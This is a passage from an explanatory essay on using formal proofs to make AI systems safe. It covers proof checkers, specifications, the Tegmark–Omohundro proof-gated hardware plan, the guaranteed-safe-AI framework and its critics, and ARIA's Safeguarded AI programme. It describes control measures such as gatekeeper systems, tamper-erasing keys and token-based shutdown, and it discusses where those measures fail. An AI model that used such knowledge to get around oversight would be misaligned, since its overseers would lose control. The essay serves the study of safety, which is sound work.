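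The con-leche kernel has been proved sound and is also fast. It checks Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. But De Moura warns that current methods for running separate checkers will not scale to the largest projects. One project already has more than 50 million lines, and some people have proposed libraries of over a billion lines.

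Any proof that a checker is consistent has to assume something. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Logicians already knew that Lean's rules are consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent together with an axiom that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Mamino (2026) proved with Lorenzo Bresolin that the two systems also prove the same theorems in a large part of mathematics that includes all of ordinary arithmetic. The logical part of the regress therefore ends in axioms that mathematicians have studied for decades without finding a contradiction. As Yampolskiy maintains, this falls short of certainty, but a contradiction in these axioms is far less likely than a mistake in the specification.

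Checking a proof with more kernels cannot detect a wrong specification, so people have to review the statement separately. A tool called Comparator makes this easier by checking that an AI model's code proves exactly the statement people supply, using only the axioms they allow. Reviewers can then concentrate on the definitions and the theorem, though they may still miss an error in them.

### What becomes scarce when proofs are cheap

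In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes how much faster it has become to produce formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 years of work. Anthropic's system produced its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. When proofs can be produced this quickly, the burden shifts to the people who must decide what is worth proving and whether a theorem means what they think it means.

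Keles argues that verifying a program used to take so long that researchers staked their reputations on the result, and other experts reviewed it and built on it. People could therefore assume that a project such as CompCert had not proved something trivial. He roughly estimates that AI may have multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than such experts can review. He writes that definitions, models of the machine and proof checkers still need review, though proofs themselves do not.

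He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the verified properties instead. By that standard, the headline result on HumanEval would be that Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, in most cases without proving anything about their answers. That claim would be less impressive but much more useful to anyone deciding whether to run the programs.

De Moura expects specification to become the main work of engineers. He suggests that a simple, slow program can serve as the specification for a fast one. For example, a program could find the shortest route through ten cities by trying every order. An AI model could then write a faster program and prove that it always gives the same answer. This avoids the empty specifications that Vempaty and colleagues found, because the slow program has to produce an answer and people can try it on examples. But this kind of specification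 can be stricter than the user needs. If two routes are equally short, the fast program must choose the same one as the slow program.

The method also requires that someone can write a correct program first, even a slow one. Keles thinks this becomes harder as software gets closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what an engine must do, but a good seat depends on comfort and taste as well as general guidelines. Engineers can still prove some facts about an interface, such as that every button responds, but this doesn't prove that people will find it easy to use.

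Mathematicians disagree about how fast to formalise mathematics. One project aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, sympathise with that goal but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Bad definitions are a likely source of trouble, because replacing one that thousands of proofs depend on may mean redoing them all. AI agents can redo the proofs with little effort, but someone first has to notice that the definition is bad.

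Some specifications also depend on choices that experts in logic have no special authority to make. De Moura gives medical devices and voting systems as examples. A proof could show that an infusion pump never exceeds a maximum dose, but doctors and regulators would have to choose the maximum, weighing the danger of an overdose against the needs of patients who require higher doses than usual. A public specification would let outsiders see what the designers had chosen and object to it, though it would not settle what the maximum should be.

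## Proposals to prove AI systems safe in the world

A proof about an infusion pump's software cannot show that a patient receives the right dose, because the dose also depends on the motor, the drug in the bag and the sensor that measures the flow. The same problem arises on a larger scale with AI systems that act in the world. Two groups of researchers have nevertheless proposed using proofs to control what AI does outside the computer.

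### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want to make a checkable proof a condition for acting at all. Their plan has four parts:

1. An AI model works out how to do a task and writes the method as an ordinary program, with a proof that the program meets a specification people have approved.
2. Computer chips check the proof and refuse to run any program that lacks one.
3. Other dangerous equipment, such as drones and DNA synthesisers, contains secure hardware that checks each action against formal rules before allowing it.
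4. A higher set of rules determines how people may change the others, for example by a particular kind of vote.

The proposal gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus. The design software would not release a design without a proof that it was safe for people, the synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off. Any one of these safeguards would stop the attack.

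An attacker might open a machine and alter it, so Tegmark and Omohundro also want sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys the machine needs. They describe chips that run only while they receive a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, so a regulator could shut down an AI system by cutting off the supply. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the goal as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics".

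They argue that only a proof of safety is enough, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, it must therefore fail in some situation that fits the axioms, and a superintelligent attacker might find that situation. But it may not be the real one. If the axioms omit the fact that a laboratory's door is locked, nobody can prove from them that intruders will stay out, even if the lock does keep them out. A proof may also exist that nobody has found yet. The lack of a known proof is a good reason to look for a weakness, but it doesn't establish that there is one.

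### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader approach that includes Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. The paper calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that, if the world model is right, the system either meets the specification or has at most a stated probability of violating it.

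The world model makes it possible to prove things about outcomes as well as outputs. Suppose a neural network controls the cooling of a vaccine store, which must stay within 1 degree of a target temperature. Once a minute the network reads the difference d from the target and chooses a correction u. According to the world model, the difference a minute later is d + u + w, where w is a disturbance between −0.2 and 0.2, such as warm air from the door. The proof has three steps:

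1. The store starts within 1 degree of the target.
2. For every d from −1 to 1, the network chooses a u that puts d + u between −0.8 and 0.8. A network verifier can realistically check this because the network has only one input.
3. The disturbance adds at most 0.2 in either direction, so the store is still within 1 degree after a minute. The same reasoning covers every later minute.

The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network's weights, but it no longer applies if a delivery driver leaves the door open and w reaches 0.5. The store may then end up 1.3 degrees from the target.

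Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such errors in the guarantee. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will stay safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With one step per minute, a year has 525,600 steps, so an ε of one in a million guarantees only a 59% chance of a safe year. To guarantee 99%, ε must be below about one in 52 million. By the 3/n rule, engineers who relied on observation alone would need to observe about 157 million minutes without an excessive disturbance, which would take 300 similar stores about a year. The guarantee therefore still depends on testing, but engineers could reuse the same observations for any network later installed in the stores.

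Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The table gives three examples for each component.

| Component | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
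| Safety specification | People's intuitive judgement of the system | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A single system can mix levels, for example by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a much looser model of the people around it.

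### A DNA synthesiser that refuses listed sequences

A DNA synthesiser builds strands from four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Suppose it must refuse any order that contains a sequence from a list of dangerous sequences. In a toy example, the list contains only GATTACA, and a customer orders CCGATTACATT. The synthesiser's program compares GATTACA with letters 1 to 7 of the order, then 2 to 8, then 3 to 9, where it finds a match and refuses the order.

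The specification is that, for every possible order, the program starts the machine only if the order contains no listed sequence. The invariant is that no match begins before the current position, so once the program has passed the last position, the whole order is clear. A program that moved ahead seven letters at a time would miss the match in the example, and an attempt to prove it correct would fail. Engineers could also prove that the software accepts a new list only with a valid digital signature, assuming that nobody can forge one.

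These proofs would not show whether the list is complete. If biologists have not listed a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it even though every theorem is true. The theorems also concern the commands that the program sends rather than the molecule that the machine produces, which is the source of the danger. The program relies on sensors to detect which chemicals the machine contains and whether anyone has opened the casing. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest checking several sensors against one another. That helps with isolated faults, but much less with a fault that affects all the sensors, just as voting helped less when separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

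Dalrymple and colleagues include this kind of narrow rule among the easier tasks, but they also describe a far more ambitious task, in which an AI agent would verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit. The agent would need a model of how molecules cause disease instead of a list. Much of the criticism concerns this more ambitious task.

### Symbols, bodies and roads

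*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later reply by one of the 2024 paper's authors, names two critiques as the most substantive. They are Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use.

Like Fetzer, Dickson objects that people can prove things about symbols but not about the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally checked the lander's software for internal bugs. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, goes further and warns that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

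Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that stating them in a world model at least lets regulators and the public challenge them. They consider current physics accurate enough for the conditions in which today's AI operates. Martinez Suñe adds, in a reply to Dickson, that the approach does not require guaranteeing a failure rate of zero. These replies answer the objection in principle, since a guarantee can include the chance that its assumptions are wrong. But someone has to estimate that chance, and for a rare or new kind of event there may be little to base the estimate on.

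Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to people, he writes, researchers would have to simulate the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even with a perfect model, researchers would need detailed data about the body's starting state, which they do not have. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer those facts from data and leave cautious margins for what remains unknown. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that meeting a requirement to prove every piece of DNA safe would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

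Defenders reply that narrow properties are enough for some threats. For example, a synthesiser that blocks a list of known pathogens would be useful even without a simulation of the body. But the list would not protect against a new virus, so this reply does not justify the broader proposal. Limiting the machine to sequences that biologists already know to be harmless would be safer, but it would rule out much of the research for which people buy synthesisers.

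Human behaviour is at least as hard to model as disease. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a suitably cautious model of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids an AI system to exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe for all of them. For a chatbot, if that set includes everything a reader might do after seeing a reply, nobody can prove that any useful reply is harmless, so someone must choose a smaller set and justify what it leaves out.

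Self-driving cars are an intermediate case. Nobody can write a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers cannot specify directly what a car's vision system should recognise. In 2022, Sanjit Seshia, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and colleagues recommended first specifying the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it must never hit anything in its path, and then deriving requirements for the parts from that.

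A car that travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and 25 metres while braking. Its vision system must therefore report any stationary obstacle while the car is still at least 35 metres away, whether or not the system can tell a pedestrian from a post. This requirement is much more precise than "recognise pedestrians". But to prove that the vision system meets it for every camera image, someone would still have to define which images contain an obstacle.

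A proof that assumes a dry road would not apply on a wet one, where the brakes work half as well and the same car needs 60 metres to stop. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, one of them can always swerve into the car and no proof is possible, so engineers have to limit what other drivers may do in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring such assumptions while the car is moving and switching to a simpler backup controller if one fails. The backup helps only if the monitor detects the failure early enough for the car to stop.

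Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", and would prefer researchers to study the threats directly. Moving the problem is worthwhile when the new problem is easier. Engineers can measure how much opening the vaccine store's door changes the temperature, which is easier than predicting the behaviour of an arbitrary network. A chatbot would need a model of everything its readers might believe and do, which would be harder to check than the chatbot itself.

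### What cheaper proofs change

Supporters also expect AI to make the work much easier. Omohundro wrote that people can already prove such properties but find it laborious, and that AI systems would probably soon do it quickly. That forecast has proved right for some software, as the machine-written proofs about open-source libraries show.

No kernel can check a world model, however. Only observations can show that a model of a disease is wrong. AI models can write candidate world models as readable programs, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. The AI models can also look for cases where two candidates disagree, but someone may still have to run an experiment to find out which is right. Dickson argues that human experts have already spent decades on these world models, so AI that only matched those experts might not bring a breakthrough in time.

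He also points out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one a proof describes, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification. The problem is worse for an online chatbot, because its users never see the computer that runs it. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help, because people would still doubt that the machine matches the one in the proof.

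### Hand-written and trained AI

If trained networks are too large to verify, developers could try to replace them with ordinary software. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn, not how they run. Training can improve a network through small adjustments to its weights, while a search through all possible programs has no similar way to improve step by step. Once training has found a good method, Tegmark and Omohundro expect ordinary software to carry it out just as well.

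For example, the small network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) limits x to the range from 0 to 1. A programmer could write an ordinary function that does the same and prove that the two always agree. The function needs a proof of safety in any case, but the proof of agreement is essential only if the network stays in use.

A large network's multiplications and additions already form a program, so turning it into code requires no new discovery, but it is hard to find a version that people or verifiers can reason about. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a set of practice problems in which researchers receive a network trained to sort lists and have to recover the sorting method it learned. Dalrymple and colleagues cite 2024 work by Michaud and others on automating this kind of extraction, but note that a skilled policy may be much more complicated than the world it acts in, just as grandmaster-level chess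 is much more complicated than the rules of the game, which fit on a page.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks replacing AI agents with verified tools would be unstable, because a user could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out each answer automatically.

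Hand-written code with a simple structure is easier to verify than a neural network, and the two can be combined. In a chess program, a network could rate the possible moves while a short hand-written routine lists the legal ones and plays whichever of them is rated highest. A proof about the routine would guarantee that the program never makes an illegal move, whatever the network's weights, but not that it plays well.

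Readable code does not provide a specification either. Seshia and colleagues note that the difficulty of defining a pedestrian affects any vision system, including one written by hand. A system can have readable code, a specification, both or neither.

| | A precise specification exists | No precise specification exists |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the program | A sorting routine | Hand-written rules for spotting rude messages |
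| People cannot read the program | An aircraft network that must not advise "clear of conflict" in a defined range of encounters | A language model that should give harmless replies |

Verifiers have proved formally stated properties of small neural networks without anyone reading the weights. A programmer can explain every line of a rule-based rudeness filter but can't prove that it catches rudeness, because rudeness has no formal definition. Extracting a program from a language model would make the model easier to read but wouldn't supply the missing definition. It might still help people notice a dangerous rule, which is a good reason to try.

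### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The programme began in mid-2024 under its first director, David Dalrymple, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

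In late 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper and moved the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

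ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. Her revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

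These changes show that supporters of the original approach now expect quicker results from software than from physical systems, because models of software are more precise and engineers can try out improvements faster. This does not mean the original approach was technically impossible.

Much of the programme's early work has been theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result as a dissertation-length definition of languages in which people and AI can write world models, specifications and proof certificates. One active project, at the University of Birmingham, studies supermartingale certificates, which can limit the probability of failure in a system with random behaviour. The basic idea is to give every state of the system a risk score that meets three conditions:

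1. The score is never negative.
2. It is at least 1 in every dangerous state.
3. From any state that is not dangerous, the average score after the next step is no higher than the current score.

If the system starts with a score of 0.01, its chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 1%. A higher chance would push the average score above 0.01, which the third condition forbids. An AI model can search for a suitable score, and a checker can then confirm the conditions without trusting the AI. Ammann expects such certificates to help with systems whose neural controllers are too complicated for a hand-written proof. The 1% bound still depends on the mathematical model of the system's random behaviour.

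One applied team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and has built mathematical models of the processes they described. It is working with companies to develop and test AI tools. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in November 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system. This is a sensible test, because attackers can look for mistakes in the specification and the assumptions as well as in the code. ARIA has not yet announced the teams it selected in an earlier round. Ammann's list of unsolved problems also includes Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof concerns the system actually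 in use.

Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that the method can work on real machines. Its researchers put formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, into several vehicles, one of them a helicopter that could carry a crew. The components withstood sustained attacks by a team of professional hackers. Since the hackers were trying to break into the software, their failure is evidence that proofs can help keep intruders out of a helicopter's computers, but not that the helicopter could never crash.
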